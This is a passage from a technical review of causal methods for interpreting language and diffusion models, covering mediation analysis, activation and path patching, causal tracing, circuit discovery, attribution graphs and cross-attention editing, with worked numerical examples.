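The strict view also has a point when a model samples its words at random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, treat the sampling noise as an exogenous variable. At each step the model writes

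next token = the token w with the largest value of logit(w) + noise(w)

A language model can choose each token by adding random noise to every candidate's logit, its score before the softmax, and picking the token with the highest total. If each noise term is drawn independently from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, this rule picks tokens with exactly the model's usual probabilities. For a given model and prompt, the noise then determines the text. To find how an existing text would have read after an edit to the model, Ravfogel and colleagues infer noise that could have produced the text, then run the edited model with the same noise.

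The choice of sampling rule can change the answer to a counterfactual question even though it doesn't change the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gave "Paris" a probability of 60% and "Rome" 40%, and wrote "Paris". An edit changes both probabilities to 50%. If the sampler writes "Paris" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the word's probability, the original number was below 0.6. If the edited model reuses that number, the chance that it still writes "Paris" is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. (With two words, the Gumbel rule gives the same answer.) If the edited model draws a new number instead, the chance is 50%. Across all runs, both versions write "Paris" half the time after the edit, so no experiment that only counts outputs can distinguish them.

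The data can't determine which rule is correct, so Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel rule by its simplicity and its long use in research on decision-making. Someone who runs the model and records its random numbers doesn't need to assume a rule, because the sampler's code is the mechanism. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to common editing techniques, they found unintended side effects. For example, edits aimed at gender also changed unrelated continuations.

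### Direct and indirect effects

A cause often affects an outcome by several routes at once. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. The pill may also lower the risk of clots by preventing pregnancies, which can themselves cause clots. Pregnancy is a mediator, a variable through which the pill affects the outcome.

Let X be the cause, M the mediator and Y the outcome. M(x) is the value the mediator takes when X = x, and Y(x, m) is the outcome when X = x and M = m. For a change in X from 0 to 1, Pearl defines

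total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The direct effect changes the cause but keeps the mediator at the value it would have had anyway. The indirect effect leaves the cause alone and gives the mediator the value it would have had after the change. (For a population, each formula takes the average over people.)

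The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. For example, suppose M = X and Y = XM + M, and X changes from 0 to 1. The total effect is 2, but the natural direct effect (changing X while holding M at 0) is 0, and the natural indirect effect (changing M from 0 to 1 while holding X at 0) is 1.

| Setting | Y = XM + M |
|---|---|
| X = 0, M = M(0) = 0 | 0 |
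| X = 1, M = M(1) = 1 | 2 |
| X = 1, M = M(0) = 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, M = M(1) = 1 | 1 |

The total effect is 2, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 1. The remaining 1 comes from the product XM, which contributes only when X and M change together. Attention heads multiply weights by values, and both depend on the input, so a transformer contains many such products. If the indirect effect through a head is 30% of the total, the direct effect is therefore not necessarily 70%.

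The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect under another definition of the indirect effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland had already defined a total indirect effect, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), in 1992. In the example it is 2, which gives the total when added to the direct effect of 0, because this definition assigns the whole product to the mediator. Some papers, including *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017), call this quantity the natural indirect effect, so the "natural indirect effect" in this example could be either 1 or 2.

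These effects are hard to measure in medicine. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To find the drug's natural direct effect, a doctor would need to give each patient the drug along with the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken without the drug. This requires testing the same patient twice or relying on extra assumptions, whereas in a neural network it requires only one more run.

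### Activation patching

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to the prompt "The nurse said that". They defined the outcome as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". This ratio was 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14, and it rose to about 13.1 when they changed "nurse" to "man". To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to its value from the "man" run. To measure the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

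The first of these two experiments is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one and let the rest of the model respond.
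4. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from the unpatched runs.
5. Repeat this for each activation of interest.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is −6 on the Colosseum prompt and +6 on the Louvre prompt. Patching one layer's activations from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run raises the difference from −6 to −3. The total effect of changing the landmark is 12, and the natural indirect effect through that layer is 3, a quarter of the total.

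The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where the model represents the language, since the landmark is the same in both. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" picks out the parts that determine which fact to retrieve. A component that does the same thing in both runs won't show up, however important it is. For instance, patching between prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum could miss a component that makes the model answer with a place name.

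Ablation replaces an activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs, so it doesn't require a second prompt. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite the objection that either replacement can put a model in a state that no real input would produce. Copying an activation from another prompt at least uses a value that the model has computed.

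Patching a component affects everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show which later components pass the effect on. Pearl's framework also covers effects along a chosen path, which are defined by feeding the changed value into some later functions and the original value into the others. Path patching does this in a network. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the result.

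The same approach can test the three routes by which the car in the first section might have become red. A researcher would save three vectors from the prompt "a blue car by the sea": the one for the colour word, the one for "car" and the one that summarises the prompt. They would then generate the red car again from the same starting noise, swapping in one saved vector at a time. If replacing only the vector for "car" turned the car blue, the encoder must have put colour information into that vector. If no single replacement changed the colour, the routes might still matter, because any one of them might be enough to keep the car red.

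### Removing a component and restoring it

The red car example shows a general problem with patching, which is that the direction matters. The clean run is the one with the right answer, and the other is the corrupted run. A researcher can remove a component by copying its corrupted activation into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or restore it by copying its clean activation into the corrupted run, which they call denoising. They stress that the two aren't symmetric.

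Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B, and is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Both components work in the clean run, and neither works in the corrupted run.

| | Clean run | Clean run with A removed | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with A restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output needs both A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either A or B is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

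If the output needs both components A and B, removing A destroys the right answer, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, removing A does nothing because B is sufficient, while restoring A brings the answer back. A researcher who only removed A or only restored it could wrongly conclude in one of these cases that A is irrelevant.

Restoring a component measures Pearl's natural indirect effect, and removing it measures Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect, where X = 1 for the clean prompt and X = 0 for the corrupted one. In the earlier example with Y = XM + M, restoring M raises the output by 1, but removing M lowers it by 2.

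Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Removing the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone brings it back, but restoring the head alone doesn't, because the neuron also depends on the embedding of "Peace". Since the neuron's saved activation already contains the result of everything before it, a successful restoration late in a network may be weak evidence of where the important computation happened.

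Researchers disagree about whether removing a component can show that it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda treat removal as a test of necessity, as do Bereska and Gavves (2024) in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Joshi and colleagues object that necessity is a counterfactual matter, although they recommend testing both directions in practice. The disagreement mostly disappears for a single prompt. If swapping in a particular corrupted activation removes the right answer, that run depended on the corrupted activation being absent. This doesn't show that the model needs the component for every prompt of the same kind, or that every other replacement would also have removed the answer.

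### Reading causes among the inputs

All these experiments concern causes inside the network. Other researchers use the framework to look for causes among the inputs, treating a trained transformer as evidence about the process that generated its data.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, start from a linear structural causal model with one variable per token:

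X = GX + ΛU, and therefore X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU

G contains the strength of each direct effect, U is independent noise, and Λ scales the noise. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹Λ adds up the effects along all paths through the graph. An attention layer computes Z = AV, where A is the matrix of attention weights and V contains the values. Rohekar and colleagues match A with (I − G)⁻¹Λ and V with U. Under this interpretation, an attention weight represents a total effect, which may include effects that pass through other tokens.

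To find the direct links, they calculate the covariance of the outputs as AAᵀ and test which tokens become uncorrelated once others are held fixed. Here is a made-up attention map for three tokens:

| Attention from | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The correlations from AAᵀ are 0.71 between tokens 1 and 2, 0.82 between tokens 2 and 3, and 0.58 between tokens 1 and 3. Since 0.71 × 0.82 = 0.58, token 2 accounts for the whole correlation between the other two. The method therefore finds no direct link between tokens 1 and 3, although the attention weight from token 3 to token 1 is one third.

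The directions of the remaining links are still unknown. The same correlations would arise if token 1 affected token 2 and token 2 affected token 3, if both effects were reversed, or if token 2 affected both of the others. Hidden common causes are also possible. Rohekar and colleagues' method therefore returns a set of graphs that fit the evidence instead of a single graph.

The theorem needs several assumptions. Each training sequence must come from its own structural causal model. Once its direct causes are fixed, a variable must be independent of everything except its effects. Every independence in the data must come from the structure of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel (the faithfulness assumption). The output vector at each position in the deepest attention layer must uniquely represent the token at that position.

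The step from attention to AAᵀ also requires the values at different positions to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues appeal to the central limit theorem to support this, but it is doubtful for real transformers, where separator tokens and attention sinks tend to have unusually short value vectors. It's also unclear what it would mean for one word in a film review to cause another. Rohekar and colleagues note that the graph may then show only which tokens are independent given others. The causal reading is more natural in their other application, recommendation, where the tokens are a user's past actions and one purchase may well lead to the next.

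Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, have a stronger result for a different kind of data. They consider measurements over time, such as readings from a network of climate sensors, and a transformer that predicts the next values from the past ones. Their theorem says that variable j directly affects variable i after a delay of ℓ steps if and only if

E[ (∂ log p(xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)² ] > 0

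The probability of the new value must be sensitive to that particular past value, on average over the data. The order of time excludes effects of later values on earlier ones, a possibility the attention-based method cannot rule out.

The theorem also requires that hidden variables not create a false dependence between a variable and something that doesn't cause it. No variable may affect another within the same time step, and the window of past values must be long enough to include every direct cause. The faithfulness assumption must hold, and the functions must be differentiable. Under these conditions the data determine a single graph.

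Wang and colleagues read the graph from layer-wise relevance propagation scores, which they use to approximate the gradients, rather than from attention weights, because deep layers mix information between positions. The theorem doesn't fully justify this method, because You and colleagues found problems with passing relevance through attention. The scores from a trained model are never exactly zero, so Wang and colleagues need a cut-off, such as keeping a fixed number of causes for each variable. In simulations, their method recovered the true graph about as well as standard causal discovery algorithms or better.

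The theorem is about the data, although the paper's title credits the transformer. Wang and colleagues say that any model that fits the probabilities well enough would work. The causal conclusion depends on the conditions. Suppose heatwaves raise ice-cream sales on the first day and drownings on the second, and the data don't include temperatures. A transformer trained on these data will learn to predict drownings from the previous day's sales. Its gradient will correctly show that sales affect the forecast, but reducing sales would not reduce drownings.

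## What have interventions shown about the pathways inside language models?

Interventions have shown that some behaviours of language models depend heavily on a small number of attention heads and MLPs. In a few cases, researchers have traced most of the pathway from the prompt to the output. Attention maps often suggested what a head was doing, but in experiments some heads with similar maps had opposite effects.

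Researchers started by looking at attention maps. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes how they found heads that seemed to link "baked" to "cake", or "her" to "lawyer". The maps suggested that these heads help the model work out grammar or reference, which researchers could then test with interventions.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Besides replacing "nurse" with "man", Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, tested attention weights directly. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If "she" is the nurse, a likely continuation is "was caring", and if "she" is the farmer, it is "was screaming". They measured bias as

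y = P("was screaming") / P("was caring")

and then changed "she" to "he". In GPT-2 small, this raised the ratio by an average of 25% on one set of such prompts, compared with 7% in an untrained copy of the network.

The mediator was a single head's attention weights. The researchers measured the indirect effect by keeping "she" in the prompt but giving the head the weights it would have had with "he". They measured the direct effect by changing the pronoun to "he" but keeping the head's weights from the "she" prompt. This is a fairer test of an attention map than shuffling it, because the model computes the substitute weights for a real prompt.

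In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. The first six heads that the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 may still matter, since their effects could cancel out.

The maps of the top heads looked specialized. One head attended to the person the stereotype picks out, another to the words just after that person, and a third to the other person. Earlier inspection of maps had suggested that one of these heads helps work out whom a pronoun refers to, and the intervention showed that the head's weights affected the output.

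For the top heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network. In a longer version of the study, Vig and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models that write text from left to right, and a weaker version of it in three models that fill in masked words. This may be because a single head changes the output only slightly, and small changes are often close to additive.

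In the experiments on neurons, by contrast, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and overwriting 4% of the neurons had as much effect as overwriting all of them. But this location is partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers overwrote neurons at the profession word, where the two prompts differ, so replacing the whole embedding there amounts to replacing the word.

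### Removing heads altogether

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, intervened more bluntly, by setting a head's output to zero. They first tested an English-to-French translation model. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part that reads the English sentence, only eight significantly changed translation quality when removed one at a time, and in four of those eight cases the quality improved.

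Next they kept only the best head in a layer and removed the other 15. In most layers, this reduced performance only slightly. The big exception was the last cross-attention layer, where the model draws on the English sentence as it translates. Keeping only one head there lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 36.05 to 22.49.

To remove heads from the whole model at once, they ranked each head by

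importance = average of | head output · gradient of the loss with respect to that output |

and took out the least important first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads without noticeable harm. A BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another could lose 40%. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply in both.

The sharp drop suggests that some heads can stand in for each other, so the results don't show that most heads do nothing. An average over a test set can also hide how much a head matters for a few unusual sentences. The rankings carried over to a second dataset to some extent, with a correlation above 0.5 between the effects of removing each head on the two datasets. Pruning shows how much a model's performance depends on a head, but not what the head does.

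### Where a model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, such as the city that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal states at every layer and position.
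2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually loses the answer.
3. They repeat the corrupted run with one clean state restored, and let everything downstream respond.

The indirect effect of that state is

P("Seattle" with noise and one state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

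Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), could recover 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also recovered some of the probability, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from those states.

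To see what produced the early site, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of the MLPs and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the late site, attention mattered more.

They also restored a clean state while keeping the MLPs at that position fixed at their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of it. So the early states seem to act through the MLPs in the middle layers. Fixing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

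Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then used this idea to rewrite facts in the model's weights. If they are right, an attention map for this prompt could show the last position attending to "Needle", but would not show the step that turned "Needle" into "Seattle". Causal tracing locates that step less precisely than it may seem to, because a state in layer 15 contains the results of every earlier layer.

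The same two sites appear in newer models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, ran causal tracing on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which write text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. In a left-to-right model, recall might happen at the last token of the subject's name because that is the first position that can draw on the whole name. In a masked diffusion model every position can do so, yet the early site was still at the last subject token.

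The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. Attention in the early layers also contributed less in Qwen and Dream. Dream may have inherited this from Qwen, since its training started from Qwen's weights.

A similar sequence appears in a task that doesn't depend on stored facts. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters short Python programs whose names or comments contradicted the code. For example, a program that tests for even numbers might be labelled as testing for odd ones. The models' accuracy at predicting the output was on average 39.7 percentage points lower than when name and code agreed.

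The researchers then copied residual-stream states between matching and conflicting versions of each program and measured how much of the difference in the models' preferred answers carried over with each state.

| Position | Layer with the largest effect (median) | Share of the difference carried over (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Intermediate tokens with a substantial effect | 10–11 | 0.52 |
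| The end of the prompt | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The results in the first and last rows are nearly guaranteed, because the two programs differ only in the changed part and the prediction comes from the final position. The middle row is more informative. In half of the runs, at most one intermediate token transferred 30% or more of the difference. In one program, that token was the "0" in the test for evenness. Abdelsalam and colleagues present this as a way to narrow the search, since patching a whole state doesn't show which heads or MLPs wrote the information there.

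### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out, head by head, the pathway GPT-2 small uses to continue prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 before the softmax. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

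They mainly used path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence but, along chosen paths, replaced a head's output with its output on a version with three unrelated names. To find which heads affect the final scores directly, they let the replaced output reach the scores through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other heads. Then they worked backwards to find the heads that affect those. They identified 26 heads of seven kinds.

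| Kind of head | Active at | Attends mainly to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | Records that the word before was "John" |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
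| Name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues used both interventions and attention maps to study the name movers. They first used path patching to find three heads with a strong positive effect on the output. In the attention maps, these heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers fed names directly through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended to nothing else. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

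An attention map alone would have been misleading here, because the negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Their value and output matrices write in the direction opposite to the name's. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Because attention weights depend on queries and keys, they patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that, when patched, made the name movers give more weight to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This experiment used the attention map as a measured outcome rather than as the explanation.

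These four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", but they pass on information about where the first one was. To find the source of this information, the researchers patched the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from sentences in which the names stood in different positions. This did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position did less than 8% as much. The earlier heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position, not the name.

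When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with averages and left the MLPs unchanged, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name. In this circuit, the model finds the answer by detecting repeated names, so mentioning Mary a second time should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" did raise the error rate, from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%.

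The account is incomplete. Removing all three name movers reduced the model's preference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model made their preferences differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original preference. Wang and colleagues didn't study what the MLPs do, although the model fails without those after the first layer. In the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affect the output don't attend to either name.

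### Attribution graphs

Finding the name circuit took a lot of manual work for one type of sentence, and the circuit covers attention but not MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method that produces a graph for almost any prompt and traces what happens in the MLPs, but takes the attention weights as given.

A single MLP neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. The method therefore uses transcoders, which are trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognizable meaning. On a typical token, about a hundred features are active out of hundreds of thousands or millions. In the version Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

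With transcoders in place of its MLPs, an 18-layer test model gave the same most likely next token as before on about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the method closes this gap by adding back the transcoders' errors as fixed quantities. It also freezes the attention weights and the scaling factors that normalize the residual stream. The only nonlinear steps left are inside the features, so the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

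contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, and the contributions to each final score add up in the same way. This lets the researchers trace contributions from the prompt's tokens through layers of features to the output. They then keep only the parts that matter most, typically a tenth of the nodes, which account for about 80% of the behaviour the full set explains.

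The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and those features lead to a feature for writing "DAG".

The repaired model is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output responded as predicted. The results generally agreed with the graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models.

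### What frozen attention leaves out

The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph can't show.

For example, suppose a feature at "Digital" has an activation of 2, a head attends to that position with a weight of 0.6, and the head's matrices turn each unit of the feature into 1.5 units of input to a later feature. The contribution is 2 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.8. Suppose also that without another feature that shaped the head's query, the weight would have been only 0.1 and the contribution 0.3. The graph still assigns all 1.8 to the feature at "Digital" and nothing to the feature that directed the head there.

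For some prompts this omits the most important step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". The graph's strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the output shows that the model answered by attending to that word, but not why it attended there.

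### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues fill the gap with query-key attributions. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream at their positions. If the residual stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W fⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query's position, bⱼ and fⱼ are those of a feature at the key's position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few readable features. The largest terms show which pairs of features made the head attend to that position. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so researchers know which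 heads to examine.

One of their examples is the prompt "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is changed to red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Features at "banana" fed into a later feature for plausible properties when the colour was yellow, and into one for statements that don't fit when it was red. The "banana" features themselves didn't explain the difference.

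One group of heads carried the information by attending from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group did so when they didn't. Query-key attributions showed that the "yellow" and "banana" features together raise the first group's attention scores and lower the second's, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite.

To test this, the researchers used the yellow prompt but suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed to "No". Changing a "No" to a "Yes" required a stronger intervention. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

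This explains a head's scores better than it explains its weights, because after the softmax a position's weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for those competing influences by hand.

In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* (NeurIPS 2025), Franco and Crovella account for the competition between positions by explaining each position's "relative attention", which is its score minus the average score of the other positions. In the earlier example "The cat slept", the scores for the three words were 0, 2 and 1, so the relative attention to "cat" is 2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Any position that receives more than an equal share of the weight has positive relative attention. Because relative attention is linear in the scores, it can be divided into contributions, which the softmax doesn't allow.

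They divide the head's relative attention in two steps. First, they use singular value decomposition to split the head's combined query and key matrix into separate channels, and keep the smallest set that accounts for the relative attention. Then they split what passes through those channels among the earlier heads, MLPs and embeddings that wrote it, and again keep the smallest set. The goal is to find components whose contributions to those channels were necessary for the head to attend there.

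There were few channels in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2 2B. Altering only the signals in them changed the models' performance on the task with the two names, although the residual stream as a whole hardly changed. Repeating the procedure backwards from head to head gives a circuit for a single prompt, without a second prompt or trained features. These circuits performed about as well as earlier ones. The method also found signals that create attention sinks, so it can help explain attention weights that have little to do with a text's content.

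A channel found this way has no label, whereas Kamath and colleagues' features usually have a readable meaning. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) narrows this difference by improving the method. It reports that the signals behind a head's attention to one token can often be described in a few words, and that the resulting circuits contain much less noise.

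## What have interventions shown about the pathways inside diffusion models?

Interventions have shown that cross-attention maps help determine an image's layout and the prompt has most of its influence in the early denoising steps. In several models, giving a different prompt to a few attention layers is enough to remove an artist's style or change an object. Researchers have had more trouble finding where a model stores its knowledge of a style or object, because restoring a layer and replacing its input can indicate different locations.

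### Copying maps into another picture

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues intervened directly on cross-attention maps in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022). They wanted to edit a generated image by changing one word of its prompt, but this usually changes the rest of the picture too. When they changed only the prompt, from "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake", and kept the same starting noise, Google's image generator Imagen drew a cake with a completely different structure.

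Their method generates both pictures together. At every denoising step, it takes the cross-attention maps from the lemon cake and uses them in place of the maps for the pumpkin cake. The value vectors still come from the new prompt, so each cross-attention head computes

output = M(lemon cake) × V(pumpkin cake)

where M contains the attention weights and V the values. The result was a pumpkin cake with the lemon cake's layout, and the lemons in one corner of the picture had turned into pumpkins.

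This is much better causal evidence than a match between a map and an object's outline. The two pumpkin cakes had the same prompt and the same starting noise, so the difference in their layouts must come from the maps. Hertz and colleagues could also preserve a single object by copying only the maps for its word. With the maps for "butterfly", they kept the same butterfly while changing what it was sitting on.

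In the shovel experiment by Tang and colleagues, the maps stayed the same while a new adjective changed what the shed was made of. The two experiments suggest that the maps mainly affect where things go and the values mainly affect what they are. But the maps can also affect what an object is. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt and copied the maps at every step, the picture still showed a bicycle. When they copied the maps only in the earlier steps, the composition stayed the same but the model could draw a car.

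The experiment doesn't show that the maps determined the layout of the original lemon cake. They may only record a layout already set by the starting noise and the attention between image patches, and copying them would transfer that layout to the new picture. The paper also relies on example images and doesn't measure how often the method works.

Hertz and colleagues could also strengthen or weaken a word's effect by multiplying its attention weights by a number between −2 and 2. This let them adjust the amount of snow in a picture of a snowy mountain. Doubling a word's weight has the same effect on a head's output as doubling its value vector. If "snowy" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of (1, 3), either change raises its contribution from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.4, 1.2). The experiment therefore shows that the word's contribution matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the attention weight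 from that of the value vector.

Controlling attention maps is now a standard way to edit images, and the survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) counts it among the most effective techniques for detailed image generation.

### Restoring one layer at a time

Cross-attention looked much less important in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, where Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion to find where the model stores knowledge about objects, styles, colours and actions. For a prompt that asked for an object in the style of Van Gogh, they added random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", which removed the style. They then copied the clean activations of one layer into the corrupted run at every denoising step and checked whether the picture matched the prompt again.

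The CLIP model scored how well each image matched its caption. A layer counted as causal if restoring it gave a score above a threshold, which was based on people's judgements of images from ten prompts per attribute. The captions in the main test included 168 about objects and 560 about styles.

Causal layers were spread throughout the U-Net, especially in the second half, where the network expands the image again. Many were self-attention layers, in which image positions attend to one another, or convolutional blocks. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. Cross-attention layers mostly had little effect, except for the one in the middle of the U-Net, which could restore an action.

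A layer can restore a style without having produced it. In Stable Diffusion, the first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so within a single step it receives nothing from the prompt. Its activations in the clean run can contain Van Gogh's style only because earlier steps put some of that style into the picture. Copying these activations at every step would repeatedly pass information about the clean picture into the corrupted run.

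This explanation is an inference from the model's design, but another of the paper's results supports it. When Basu, Zhao and colleagues added noise to the whole text embedding, restoring the activations of certain layers still brought the image close to the original, so those activations must already have held much of what the prompt contributed.

In the text encoder, by contrast, they found only one causal site, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In language models, Meng and colleagues had instead traced factual recall to MLPs in the middle layers.

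Basu, Zhao and colleagues tested this self-attention layer by changing one of its weight matrices so that the text encoder would treat one phrase like another. The edits removed styles and objects from the model's images, but the same kind of edit in the other 11 self-attention layers did not. They also edited the layer to update the model's knowledge of who was president of the United States. The CLIP score for the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

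### Giving a few layers a different prompt

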